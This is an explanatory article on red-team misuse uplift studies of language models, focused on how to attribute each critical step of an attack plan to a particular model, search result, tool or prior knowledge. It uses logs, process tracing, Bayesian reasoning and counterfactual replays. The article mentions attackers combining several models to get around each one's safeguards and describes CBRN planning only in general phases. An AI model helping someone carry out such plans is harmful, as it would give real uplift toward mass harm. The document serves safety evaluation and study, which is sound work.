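# Crediting steps in a red team's plan to the models, searches and tools that supplied them

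## What does it mean to credit a step to a model, a search result or a tool?

A misuse red team is a person or group who plays the attacker in a study. Participants receive a scenario, a time limit and a set of tools, then either write a plan for causing serious harm or carry out a harmless task that stands in for part of one. Companies that develop large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) run these studies, often before releasing a model, to learn how much it would help someone with bad intentions. The tools usually include web search and may include several models, databases and software for writing code, so a plan mixes material from many sources. Step-level attribution is the attempt to identify which model, search result, tool, teammate or prior knowledge supplied each step that a given plan depends on.

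The choice of tools limits what a red team can find. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, compares red teaming to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. A team with lockpicks and rope tests the building, while a team with personnel files tests the staff. Similarly, a finding about a model depends on what else the participants could use.

### Arms, uplift and the plan as a chain

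A red team that writes an alarming plan with a model's help shows that such a plan is possible, but not how the same people would have done without the model. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues, who interviewed 16 researchers with experience of running trials, note that red-teaming often has too little experimental control to support firm claims about cause. Evaluators therefore divide participants into arms, which are groups whose members all have the same tools, such as "internet only" or "internet plus model". Uplift is how much better participants do with a model than with the comparison tools. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains in its survey of methods that evaluators take the difference in performance between the arms as evidence of what the model contributes to real-world risk.

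Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe one of the largest studies of this kind, by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Each of the 527 non-expert participants counted as a red team. One group planned with ordinary web search, a second planned with a pre-release model, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Every plan followed a fixed chain of phases, such as acquiring resources, production, deployment and evading defences. At least two technical and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether a model had helped. The technical experts rated the accuracy and completeness of each phase on an 11-point scale and estimated its chance of success, and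 both panels estimated the chance that the whole plan would work. Gupta and colleagues also tried to give each group a similar mix of prior experience with language models. Random assignment, where a study uses it, also evens out, on average, the characteristics that nobody measured.

The chain of steps matters because one failed step can make the whole plan fail. A critical step is one without which the plan fails, and its source is whatever supplied it. A phase may contain several critical steps, each with a different source.

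### Three questions about one step

Someone who says that "the model gave them step B" may mean any of three things.

Crediting a step to a model, a search result or a tool may be a claim about provenance, the recorded path by which the content reached the plan. If a model's answer appears in a chat log at 10:40 and the same wording is in the plan at 10:45, the path is fairly clear.

Crediting a step to a source may instead mean that the step would have been missing or wrong without that source. A log can't establish this directly because it records only what the participant did, not what the same participant would have done without the source.

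A model provides uplift if people with access to it succeed more often, on average, than people without it. This can be true even if the model didn't improve a particular plan.

The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A participant in an "internet plus models" arm has two models and web search, and writes a plan with four critical steps, A to D, all correct. The last two columns give the share of participants in each arm who got the step right.

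| Step | Source in this plan | Missing or wrong without the models? | Internet only | Internet plus models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Model 1 | No. The participant already had a web page open with the same content. | 90% | 90% |
| B | A web page | Yes. The participant found the page with a search term from Model 2, after several failed searches. | 30% | 50% |
| C | Model 2 | Yes. The answer replaced a wrong value in the participant's notes. | 40% | 40% |
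| D | Prior knowledge | No. | 45% | 60% |

If credit depends on provenance, the models get credit for A and C, the steps they supplied. If it depends on necessity, they get credit for B and C, which the plan would have lacked without them. If it depends on the comparison between arms, they get credit for B and D, the steps that showed uplift. Each criterion credits the models with a different pair of the four steps.

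All of this can happen without any error. In the example, step C shows no uplift because Model 2 misled as many participants as it corrected, though this participant was one of those it corrected. Step D shows uplift because others did not know the answer and asked a model, whereas this participant already knew it. The example stipulates the middle column, but in a real study an analyst has to infer it from traces such as the failed searches before step B.

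### Effects of causes and causes of effects

Statistics and law have long separated two questions that correspond to uplift and necessity. One is what would follow from something a person could do (the effects of a cause), and the other is what brought about something that has already happened (the causes of an effect). Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, introduce the distinction through a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to establish that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had done so in the individual cases. They lost. The court left the first point open only for the highest dose, and held that the plaintiffs could not establish the second for the two women whose cases it examined closely.

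Dawid and Musio then ask different questions about one patient, Juanita. If she is still deciding whether to take the drug, she needs to compare her chance of diabetes with it and without it, and good data on similar people can inform both figures. If she has already taken the drug for three years and developed diabetes, both events are known, and the only uncertainty is whether the drug caused the diabetes. Under the "but for" test that courts sometimes apply, it did if she would have stayed well without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened if she had not taken the drug. Even plentiful data from other patients generally give only a range for the probability that the drug was responsible.

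A randomised trial of a model answers the first sort of question, about the effects of a cause. Step-level attribution tries to answer the second sort, about the cause of an effect, for every critical step. Establishing a step's provenance is like finding out whether Juanita took the drug at all, which, as Dawid and Musio point out, would not show that the drug made her ill. The analyst of a red team has an advantage over the court here, because a passage in a plan may match a model's answer almost exactly. Such a match is strong evidence that the passage came from the model, but little evidence of what the participant would have found by another route.

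The "but for" test also needs a precise alternative to compare with what happened. Dawid and Musio ask whether the comparison for Juanita is a lower dose, a shorter course or no drug at all, and each choice can give a different answer. A red team with several sources faces the same choice. If Model 1 and Model 2 would both have supplied a step, neither was necessary by itself, although the participant needed one of the two. A claim that a step "needed AI" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which tools the participant would still have had.

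*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) takes up John Stuart Mill's 1843 warning that it is usually much easier to find out what a cause does than what caused a given effect. The economics working paper *Why ask Why?* reports that some researchers dismiss the search for causes as "cocktail party chatter", but defends it as a way of checking models and generating hypotheses. Even this modest role is useful to a red-team analyst, who can use a log that ties step B to a search term from Model 2 to decide what to vary in the next trial. Dawid and Musio are a little more hopeful about single cases, since knowing the mechanism between exposure and outcome can narrow the range of possible answers.

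### Counting steps by arm is still a comparison between arms

A trial that measures its outcome step by step still does not credit each step to a particular source. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomised 153 novices to two arms for eight weeks of laboratory tasks. One arm had only the internet. The other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and could switch among them or use several at once. On 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the arm with models got through.

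The figures indicate that people with access to the whole bundle tended to get further, but they do not show that the models supplied 21 steps. A participant in that arm may have taken any given step from one of three companies' models, from a website, or from trial and error at the bench. Hong and colleagues recorded chat logs and search histories, which could be used to attribute steps to sources, but a count of completions by arm does not use them.

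The phase-by-phase scores that Gupta and colleagues collected are of the same kind. They also cannot serve as assignments of credit, because a grader has to see where content came from to credit it, and the experts did not know which plans were made with a model's help. Withholding this information kept the experts' expectations from affecting the comparison between groups.

### Why evaluators want the finer answer

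The need to credit steps to their sources is greatest when participants combine tools. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) let novices use a range of models freely, and note that sustained studies before a model's release typically test one model at a time. Attackers can combine pieces from several models and get around the safeguards of each. Many of the novices with models (83.1%) tried to verify what they read, and about half (51.9%) expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. A step that one model proposed and another confirmed can reasonably be credited to both.

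In such a study the arms differ by the whole bundle, so a developer cannot tell from the result whether its own model was the one that mattered. More arms would help, but testing every combination of three models would take eight groups, including one with no model. At about 45 people per group, roughly the size that Gupta and colleagues used, that is about 360 participants for a single domain. Analyzing logs from an existing arm would take far fewer resources. In the invented example, the logs would point to Model 2, because the participant could have done without Model 1 even though it supplied all of step A.

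Developers also have to decide which step to protect. After Gupta and colleagues found uplift in the radiological domain, Amazon added training data aimed at the specific uplift they had identified and updated its content filter. Developers can use scores by phase to direct that work to the right part of the plan, but the scores are less useful for distinguishing a step that the participant could find only through the model from one that the model merely delivered faster. A refusal leaves the plan incomplete only in the first case, because in the second the participant can use a search engine instead.

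A null result on a whole task can hide a model's effect on individual steps. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of the arm with models and 6.6% of the internet arm completed the core sequence of tasks. Progress through the intermediate steps tentatively suggests that the models helped, and the researchers acknowledge that so few people finished in either arm that the trial had little power to detect an effect. The invented figures illustrate the same problem. If success on each step were independent of the others, about 5% of the internet-only arm and 11% of the arm with models would get all four steps right. With 50 people in each arm, that is two or three successes against about five, a difference that chance could easily produce, even though the models raise success on two of the four steps. For this reason, several of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommend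 measuring each sub-task separately. One of them adds that a null result on one pathway to harm does not rule out uplift on the pathways that the study left out.

A study can also find no benefit from a model because participants' other materials already gave them the help they needed. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models did better on seven of eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, a long virology exercise, they scored 0.534, against 0.582 for novices without models. The researchers suspect that giving every participant the key scientific paper left much less for a model to add. An omission in the participants' instructions and some refusals by the models also make the result harder to interpret. Comparing the two groups' scores gives much the same result whether the models had nothing to offer or the paper had already supplied it. A record of where each participant's answer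 came from could help distinguish these two cases.

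## What has to be recorded to know where a step came from?

To trace a step, an analyst needs a record of how its content got into the plan from a model, a web page or a person. The finished plan seldom contains this record. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, staff deleted phrases such as "the LLM told me..." to keep the experts' scoring blind. A team that also wants to credit steps should keep the unedited version.

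An analyst needs different kinds of records to trace the steps in a plan. The invented participant in the previous section, for example, drew four steps from two models, a web page and prior knowledge.

### Chat transcripts and model versions

A chat transcript with timestamps shows when a model first offered a step. In the example, it would contain Model 1's answer on step A and Model 2's correction to step C. It would also contain the search term Model 2 suggested for step B, but not the content of that step.

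A transcript also doesn't show whether the participant read an answer or believed it. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology lab. Half had OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet. Some users found the model's answers so detailed that sifting through them slowed the work. A participant can easily miss a correct step in such an answer and find it elsewhere later.

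The transcript also has to include non-text uploads such as images, because a question about an image makes little sense without it. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 60% of the participants with models uploaded images for analysis. Software for online experiments already stores much of the rest. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes a tool that saves each message with its time, the system message (standing instructions to the model), and identifiers for the participant, experiment and conversation.

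Analysts also need to know exactly which model gave the answer. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed, while preparing a cybersecurity study, that public models could run code and install software tools. Later, what appeared to be the same model refused more often, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. The researcher warned that a team that missed such an update during a three-month study would be "comparing apples and oranges". Changes to safety filters, plugins or the system prompt, often made without notice, can have the same effect.

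Paskov and colleagues explain that if an update reaches all participants at once, a comparison between arms can remain valid, although it then measures the effect of a changing system. Even a uniform update makes it harder to attribute individual steps. An analyst can ask Model 1 afterwards whether it would also have suggested the search term for step B, but the answer means little if the model has changed. The log should therefore include the model's version, settings and full answer. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers keep versions fixed during a study or give researchers access to saved snapshots, both of which require the developers' cooperation.

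Announced changes are easier to handle. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 on day 28 of their trial and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the date of a conversation limits which models the participant could have used.

### Searches, web pages and tool calls

Search history records the participant's queries, and browser history records the pages they opened. For step B, these records would show several failed searches, then a search using the term from Model 2, then the useful page. That sequence is better evidence that the term mattered than the web page alone. For step A, browser history would show that the participant had opened a page with the same content before asking Model 1, though not whether they had read it.

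The log should include a copy of what the participant saw as well as the web address, because pages change and a search engine may return different results the next day. Video is even harder to trace, since an entry for a long video doesn't show which part the participant used. Participants in both arms of Hong and colleagues' trial used YouTube.

Tool calls are requests that the participant or a model makes to a program, such as a database query or a calculation. The log should include both the input and the output, because a model may summarise a result wrongly. An analyst with only the summary could blame the database for the model's mistake, or credit the model with a value it looked up.

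### Screen recordings and observers

Screen recordings can show what a participant did between getting an answer and writing a draft. They capture scrolling, switching windows, and copying and editing passages in any program. But they take a long time to review, and the participant may not have read a page that stayed on the screen for two minutes.

Hong and colleagues used a lighter method, monitoring software that tracked applications, active windows, documents and screen time. An analyst can tell from such data that someone moved from a chat to a document, but not necessarily which sentence they took from the chat.

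Work away from the computer needs an observer. During early sessions at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The transcript would contain the instruction, but only someone who could see the equipment would know it was wrong. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that several observers take notes independently, since one person may miss or misread an event. They also advise observers to record what participants do with the AI system and not to infer what the participants are thinking. An observer can report that a participant followed the model's instruction, but should leave open whether the participant already knew what to do.

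Staff can also be the source of a step. When participants in the pilot got stuck, an expert offered help, for example with writing another prompt. In the transcript, that prompt would look like the participant's own idea. Unless staff log such help, an analyst may credit the participant or the model with the expert's contribution.

### Drafts, notes and answers collected at intervals

A document's revision history shows when a step first appeared and how it changed. For step C, it would show the wrong value, the replacement and the time of the edit. Notes can show an idea before it reaches the plan, but an analyst also needs to know when they were written. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to take notes in an online document and upload it as a PDF at the end. A PDF preserves the final text but not the order in which someone wrote it, so an analyst would also need the original document's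 revision history.

Zhang and colleagues also collected a "best guess" and a confidence score from 1 to 100 every 30 minutes. If an answer changes between two checkpoints, the analyst can look for the cause in that half hour. But a participant may consult several models and a dozen pages in that time, and the tasks with a 90-minute limit could have only two interim answers before the final one.

In Gupta and colleagues' study, the record is even coarser for the group that received the model only on the second day. A step that appears only in the second version of a plan was added after the participant gained access to the model. The participant could still have thought of it on their own, since the second session gave them four more hours.

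### Does observation change how people work?

Thinking aloud, in which participants say what they are thinking as they work, can reveal sources that no computer log contains. For example, someone might say "I remember this from a course" while writing step D. However, talking may change how participants do the work.

The best-known evidence comes from psychology, not from red-team studies. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can voice thoughts they are already having without changing how accurately they perform, but that asking them to explain or describe their thinking makes them produce thoughts they might not otherwise have had. In a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies, Fox, Ericsson and Best found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on accuracy compared with working silently, while explaining tended to improve performance. Both tended to slow people down. Ericsson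 was testing his own theory, but the result at least gives red-team researchers a reason to word their instructions carefully.

The instruction "Say what you are thinking" is safer than "Tell us where you got each step", which asks for an explanation and could prompt participants to check a source they would otherwise have accepted. Even the safer instruction may slow participants down, which matters in a study like Gupta and colleagues', where the first session lasted six hours and participants worked under time pressure. Researchers could ask only some participants in each arm to think aloud, then compare their plans with those of the others.

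Zhang and colleagues asked most of their questions after the task, including what had triggered any "aha!" moments and what participants had mainly used the models for. Asking afterward avoided changing the work, but participants may have forgotten the answers by then. The regular checkpoints could influence the work, because participants were to stop once they judged they had made no substantive progress since the last one.

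The effect of being recorded is harder to isolate in these studies. Hong and colleagues tracked computer use in both arms, so comparing the arms cannot show how the tracking affected participants. A participant who knows that researchers will read the chat may ask fewer naive questions or avoid prompts that look suspicious. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that observers can contaminate the results by interacting with participants, and they recommend clear rules about when to intervene. They did not measure that effect, but they caution that, because they helped people who were stuck, the success rates are an unreliable guide to what participants could have done alone.

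### A minimal record for one step

For each critical step, a log needs at least the time, the query, the returned content, what the participant copied or changed, and the step's first appearance in the plan. An entry for step B might look like this:

| Field | Entry for step B |
|---|---|
| Time | Search at 11:02; page at 11:04; edit to the plan at 11:11 |
| Query | The exact search term, with a link to Model 2's answer at 10:58 |
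| Returned content | Saved copies of the search results and the web page |
| Copied or changed | Participant pasted two sentences, then shortened them |
| First appearance | Draft 7, at 11:11 |

A tool such as Simple Chat can fill in the first three fields for a conversation with a model, but the last two require a record of the document. The link in the second field is easy to omit, and without it the history of step B does not include Model 2.

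PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), gives researchers a common structure for such entries, with three basic parts. Entities are things such as an answer, a web page or a draft. Activities, such as a search or an edit, use or produce entities. Agents are the people, organisations or software responsible for the activities.

For step B, the entities are Model 2's answer, the search term, the web page and drafts 6 and 7. The participant is the agent who carried out the search and the edit. The edit used draft 6 and the web page, and produced draft 7. PROV can also record that one entity derives from another, so the analyst can trace the new passage in draft 7 back to the web page, and the search term back to Model 2's answer.

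The standard leaves some decisions to the researchers. *LLMography* (Bousmah, 2026), a proposal for auditing conversations with language models, notes that general provenance models do not directly specify how to represent prompts, corrections, or suggestions that a person accepts or rejects. The log should include rejected suggestions. If Model 1 had offered the content of step B earlier and the participant had ignored it, the web page would still be the source, but the participant could also have got the step from Model 1.

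Bousmah also tested a program that rates how well a conversation accounts for the final product. Across 19 reports on engineering students' conversations, those with command logs, records of file inspections and named files generally scored higher. But a language model produced the scores from the conversations themselves, so they are weak evidence that anyone could reconstruct the true source of a passage. A derivation link in PROV is likewise only as reliable as the evidence of the person or program that entered it.

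### Sources inside other sources

Some tools retrieve content from other sources and pass it on to the participant. Zhang and colleagues gave participants Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. Their platform automatically logged queries to the other models but not to this one, so participants had to export their reports and upload them. A step in the plan could come from one of these reports, which in turn took it from a web page.

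The record should include both the model's report and the page it cites, because a developer may want to know what its model delivered, and an analyst may ask whether someone with an ordinary search engine could have found the same step. The analyst still has to open the page and check that it contains the step. If it does not, the model may have supplied the content from its training, combined several pages or made a mistake.

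Search engines create the reverse problem when they place an AI-written summary above the results. The search history shows a normal query, so an analyst may credit "web search" with a passage that a model wrote. Zhang and colleagues told participants without models to use the "Web" tab, which leaves out Google's AI Overview, and Hong and colleagues blocked such summaries for their internet-only arm. These measures protect the comparison between arms, but to trace a step in an arm where summaries are available, the analyst needs a copy of the results page as the participant saw it.

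### What remains outside the logs

When a step comes from a participant's prior knowledge, there is no query to record. Hong and colleagues measured experience in biology on a 30-point scale, which indicates how much a participant is likely to know but not whether they knew step D. Researchers could ask participants to write down what they already know before they open any tools. This would capture step D if the participant thought to include it, but the exercise may also help them plan.

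A participant can also remember an idea from a source but mistake it for their own, which psychologists call cryptomnesia. In a trial with 39 sessions over eight weeks, someone may read a model's explanation in the second week and use it in the fifth. With complete transcripts, an analyst can find the explanation and confirm that the participant had the opportunity to learn from it, but cannot tell whether they remembered it. The participant's own account may be sincerely wrong.

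Participants may also use tools from outside the study. Hong and colleagues provided the computers and blocked access to language models for the internet-only arm, but 4 of its 76 participants still reported occasionally using AI. Excluding them did not change the trial's conclusions, though others may have used AI without admitting it. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out such use, but thought it unlikely for most of the written tasks because those participants mostly worked on site and were paid by the hour, with no performance bonus.

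The researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest restricted laptops, blocked websites, monitoring, and an "amnesty" in which participants can admit violations without penalty. Participants may also pass ideas to one another, so any study of groups should log conversations between teammates.

These gaps make it risky to label a step "prior knowledge" just because it has no matching log entry. The step may come from the participant's education, a half-remembered answer, a teammate or a private phone. An analyst who credits all such steps to prior knowledge will overstate what the participant brought to the study, especially if the logs are incomplete. "Source unknown" is more accurate unless an early draft, a test before the study or a remark at the time is evidence that the participant already knew the step.

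### What uplift studies have recorded

The four studies below differ widely in what they recorded, partly because each was designed to compare arms or describe behaviour, not to trace every step.

| Study | Record of AI use | Other records | Main difficulty in tracing a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Chat logs and amount of use by model | Search history, applications, active windows, documents, lab notebooks | Bench work and use outside study hours |
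| Zhang and colleagues | All model queries on the platform; uploaded Deep Research reports | Notes; best guess and confidence every 30 minutes; reflections after the task | Web searches happen outside the model platform; many events can fall between two answers |
| Gupta and colleagues | 6,829 conversations with 27,766 prompts and responses | Plans in a structured form, with first- and second-day versions for one group | The study describes no search log, and staff removed mentions of the model from plans |
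| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Observers' notes on how participants used the AI system | Results for each day; notes on use of the internet and equipment | Notes depend on what observers noticed, and experts helped participants |

Hong and colleagues have the broadest computer record of the four. Participants with models averaged 23 prompts a day, and participants across the whole trial averaged 37 sessions. If those averages hold for all 77 people in the arm with models, the transcripts contain about 65,000 prompts. Common identifiers and synchronised clocks would make it much easier to match the transcripts with the search histories and notebooks.

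Public descriptions may leave out records that a team kept. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that developers' reports often make it hard to learn even whether participants had a day or a week for a task. Researchers expected to leave three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews unpublished because of security or commercial concerns. Only one of the 16 people interviewed worked at an AI company, so the interviews give a limited view of what developers record internally.

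Several of those interviewed stressed that studies with AI produce unusually rich logs of prompts, intermediate outputs, tool use and successive revisions. After a trial, researchers can use these logs to check what participants did and how much they used the model, and to adjust the analysis for people who broke the rules or dropped out. Paskov and colleagues think the logs complement good experimental design but cannot replace it. For example, an analyst may learn from the logs that a model changed halfway through, but cannot recover the answers the old version would have given to later participants. Missing drafts and web pages cannot be recovered either, so a team that intends to credit steps has to set up its record-keeping before the first session.

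## How does an analyst get from a log to a credited step?

After the study, the analyst has to use the plan, drafts and logs to choose between rival explanations of how each step got into the plan. Political scientists have a similar problem when they explain a single war or tax reform. They use process tracing, which tests rival explanations of one case against the traces each would leave. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, stresses that this evidence often forms a sequence in time, which suits timestamped logs. No published misuse study appears to have used the method on every critical step of a plan, so the procedure and log examples below are adaptations.

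### From the plan to a list of candidates

The analyst starts with the plan alone and splits it into steps. It makes sense to separate two parts if they could have come from different sources, or if one could be wrong while the other is right. If a whole phase counts as one step, a model that supplied a single detail shares credit with half a dozen web pages. Very small steps produce hundreds of entries that nobody needs to trace.

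Next, a subject expert marks the critical steps. A step is critical if the plan would not work with that step missing or wrong. The expert must do this before anyone reads the logs, because an analyst who has just read a striking answer from Model 2 will be tempted to decide that the step it supplied was critical. If the plan contains two interchangeable routes to the same result, neither route is critical by itself, and the expert should mark the pair. Two experts may mark different steps, so a team should ask more than one.

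The analyst then lists every source that could have supplied each critical step: each model, the web pages, other tools, teammates, staff, prior knowledge, and something outside the log. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) uses an invented murder to show why such a list has to be specific. Investigators find suspect A's glove at the scene. If the only other suspect is a stranger, the glove is hard to explain unless A is guilty, but if the other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it, the glove is much weaker evidence against A. Listing "not Model 1" as a single alternative would be like grouping the stranger and the spouse as "someone other than A", because it combines a web page, a teammate and the participant's memory, which would all leave different traces.

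Before opening the logs, the analyst writes down those expected traces. If Model 2 supplied the value in step C, its reply should contain the value and the draft should change afterwards. If the value came from a web page, the browser history should include a page that has it. Writing these predictions first makes it harder to treat whatever turns up as support for a favoured candidate. The analyst also has to search equally thoroughly for every candidate. Chat transcripts are usually easier to search than web pages or conversations, so someone who only looks for matching text will credit models too often.

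A missing trace is stronger evidence against a source when the log is more complete. Suppose the browser log captures 95% of the pages that participants open. A step from the web would then leave no trace only 5% of the time, so finding no trace cuts the odds that the step came from the web by a factor of 20. If the log captures only half the pages, finding no trace cuts those odds by a factor of two.

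Finally, the analyst weighs the traces, assigns credit and records a confidence level. If no candidate reaches a threshold that the team set in advance, say 0.9, the entry should be "cannot tell". This can happen even with complete logs, when two well-documented sources both fit. The results should include the number of these entries. If the analyst credits models with three of ten critical steps and cannot tell for another four, models may have supplied anywhere from three to seven.

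### Four tests for a trace

In 1997, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence by asking whether a trace would almost certainly exist if the hypothesis were true, and whether it would exist only if the hypothesis were true. The answers produce four tests, and Collier sets out what passing or failing each one implies for a hypothesis and its rivals.

In a hoop test, the analyst looks for a trace that a true hypothesis would almost certainly leave, but that other hypotheses might leave too. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. If not, the accused is innocent, but being there proves little. Suppose the participant wrote step D in their notes at 9:50, and Model 1 first mentioned it in a reply at 10:20. The hypothesis that this reply supplied the step fails the hoop test, though the analyst should still check that the two clocks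 agree and that no earlier conversation contained the step. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because a participant who gets a long overview from a model in the first five minutes will write almost everything in the plan after it.

Smoking-gun evidence is the reverse. It is unlikely to exist unless the hypothesis is true, but its absence does not rule the hypothesis out. In a log, the best example is a distinctive error that appears in both the model's reply and the plan. Correct content is weaker evidence because anyone who knows the subject might write the same thing, while two people seldom make the same odd mistake independently. A shared error is also weaker evidence if dozens of websites repeat it, because the red team could have copied it from one of them.

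Some traces fit one hypothesis slightly better than the others, and Van Evera called these "straws in the wind". For example, the participant may have been chatting with Model 2 for most of the half hour before step C appeared. One such clue isn't enough to settle where the step came from, but five independent clues that each favour Model 2 by two to one together favour it by 32 to one.

A doubly decisive test confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the rest, like a bank camera that films the face of every robber. Software that records every copy and paste comes close. If it shows a passage going from Model 2's reply into the draft, the analyst knows where the passage came from. If the record is complete and shows no such paste, the participant did not paste the passage, but they may still have read the reply and typed the step from memory. The record is therefore only a smoking-gun test of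 whether Model 2 supplied the step, since a paste would confirm it but the absence of one would not rule it out.

Collier warns against applying the four categories rigidly, since the same trace can count as a different test depending on what the researcher already knows. Fairfield and Charman would drop the categories because the strength of evidence varies by degree. They cite a published example of a smoking gun in which the evidence had a 20% chance of appearing if the hypothesis was true and a 5% chance if it was false. They consider that four-to-one ratio too weak to call a smoking gun.

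### Putting a number on a shared error

Suppose Model 1's reply on step A misspells the name of an organisation, and the plan contains the same misspelling. Before looking at the spelling, the analyst assigns a prior probability of 0.5 to the step having come from Model 1. If it did, the misspelling had a 0.6 chance of reaching the plan, because the participant might have corrected it or reworded the sentence. If the step came from elsewhere, the chance of the same misspelling was 0.02.

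Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of those two chances:

odds that Model 1 was the source = (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.6 / 0.02) = 30 to 1

Odds of 30 to 1 are a probability of 30/31, or about 0.97. If the plan had spelled the name correctly, the ratio would have been 0.4 to 0.98, and the probability would have fallen to about 0.29. Finding the error therefore raises the odds thirtyfold, while its absence lowers them by a factor of only about 2.5, an asymmetry typical of smoking-gun evidence.

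The analyst can roughly estimate both chances from the study itself. Passages that participants demonstrably pasted from a model show how often an error survives editing, and plans from the internet-only arm show how often it appears without a model. If one plan in 50 from that arm has the misspelling, the rate is 0.02, but with so few plans the true rate could easily be several times higher. If it were 0.1, the ratio would be six to one and the probability about 0.86.

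The result also depends on the prior. An analyst who began with a prior of 0.1 would end at about 0.77. Fairfield and Charman suggest giving all the rival hypotheses equal priors, trying several sets of priors, or reporting only the ratio so that readers can supply their own. They measure the strength of evidence in decibels, where each tenfold change in the odds is 10 decibels. They treat evidence as decisive at roughly 30 decibels, or 1,000 to 1. A ratio of 30 to 1 is about 15 decibels. Even if the probabilities are accurate, an analyst who assigns credit at 0.97 a hundred times will be wrong about three times.

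A second misspelling in the same passage multiplies the odds by another 30 only if the two errors are independent. If Model 1 was not the source and one of its odd errors still got into the plan, the likely reason is that the model and the participant drew on the same web page, which probably contains the second error too. The second error might then have a probability of 0.9 if Model 1 was the source and 0.6 if it was not. That would raise the odds to 45 to 1, compared with 900 to 1 if the errors were independent.

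The same possibility can weaken the evidence from the first error. In the invented example, the participant already had a web page open with the content of step A. If the page spells the name correctly, the calculation doesn't change. If the page has the misspelling and would have passed it on half the time, the comparison is between 0.6 for Model 1 and 0.5 for the page. Starting from even odds, the probability that Model 1 was the source is only about 0.55, so the entry should be "cannot tell".

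Participants' statements need similar care. Fairfield and Charman advise researchers to treat the evidence as "the source stated X" and to ask how likely that statement would be under each hypothesis. Participants in a study of AI may be quick to credit the AI. If they would credit Model 1 80% of the time when it supplied the step and 40% of the time when it did not, a statement crediting it only doubles the odds that it supplied the step.

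All these figures involve judgment, and Fairfield and Charman concede that assigning numbers to qualitative evidence is to a considerable degree arbitrary. The process is also slow. Their worked example, on a tax reform in Chile, compares four hypotheses on six pieces of evidence, and a plan with ten critical steps would need ten such analyses. It makes sense to keep explicit numbers for the steps that matter most or that analysts dispute, so that they can at least see which probability they disagree about. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of a later book by the same pair, Bennett (2022) expects the formal logic to help even researchers who prefer to use it informally. He repeats a colleague's remark that it brings more transparency to judgments researchers had to make anyway.

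### Why 0.97 leaves necessity open

The analyst is now fairly sure that Model 1 supplied step A, but the calculation doesn't show whether the participant needed Model 1. Someone who would have been stuck without it could have copied the misspelling, and so could someone who would otherwise have turned to the open web page a minute later. The misspelling is about equally likely in both cases, so it doesn't change the odds that the participant needed Model 1.

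To judge necessity, meaning whether the participant would have missed the step without the models, an analyst has to consider a separate set of rival explanations and look for separate evidence. Useful evidence includes failed searches, an abandoned draft, a page the participant had already opened, and a test of their knowledge from before the study. The internet-only arm gives a starting estimate. In the invented figures, 90% of that arm got step A right, so the chance that a typical participant would have missed it without the models is about 0.1. This participant already had the page open, so their chance of missing it is lower still.

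Only 30% of the internet-only arm succeeded at step B, so the starting probability that the participant would have failed it without the models is 0.7. Suppose several failed searches in a row are three times as common among people who never find the page as among those who eventually do. The odds of failure then rise from 7:3 to 7:1, a probability of about 0.88. The analyst can reasonably write "probably needed the models". This estimate is less reliable than the 0.97 because it assumes that the participant resembles people in the other arm, and nobody can check it against what happened.

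### Restarting the work without the source

The most direct test of necessity is a counterfactual replay. The researcher restores the work to the moment just before the step, removes the source and lets it continue without that source. Model 2 suggested the search term for step B at 10:58, so the replay would start at 10:57, with draft 6, the same notes and open tabs, and the same amount of time left. If the participant still reaches step B, they did not need Model 2 for it.

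Blocking only Model 2 tests whether the step required that model, and blocking both models tests whether it required any model. The researcher also needs some runs with Model 2 available, because a participant might miss the step the second time by chance, even with every source they had before.

The same participant cannot repeat the work afresh, because by the end of the study they know step B. Telling them to ignore it doesn't help much, since they also know that a useful page exists and which searches failed. Waiting a year would let them forget some of this, but they would also learn other things. Software agents are easier to rerun because researchers can often restore an earlier state.

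New participants can take over from draft 6 instead. They lack the first person's unwritten thoughts, so their results describe people in a similar position, not the original participant. Suppose 200 of them continue the work, with a random half given Model 2, and 70 of the 100 with the model reach step B, compared with 30 of the 100 without it. If the two groups are alike, about 30 of those with Model 2 would have reached step B without it, so at least 40 of the 70 successes depended on the model. All 70 may have, if the 30 who could have managed without Model 2 were the 30 it confused. The chance that a person who reached step B with Model 2 needed it is therefore between 57% and 100%, before allowing for sampling error. Dawid and Musio describe the same kind of range for the patient who took Lipitor.

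A replay on this scale is a small randomised trial of one step. A team could run one for a step that a decision about safeguards depends on, but it would not have the resources to run one for every step in a plan.

### When several sources share a step

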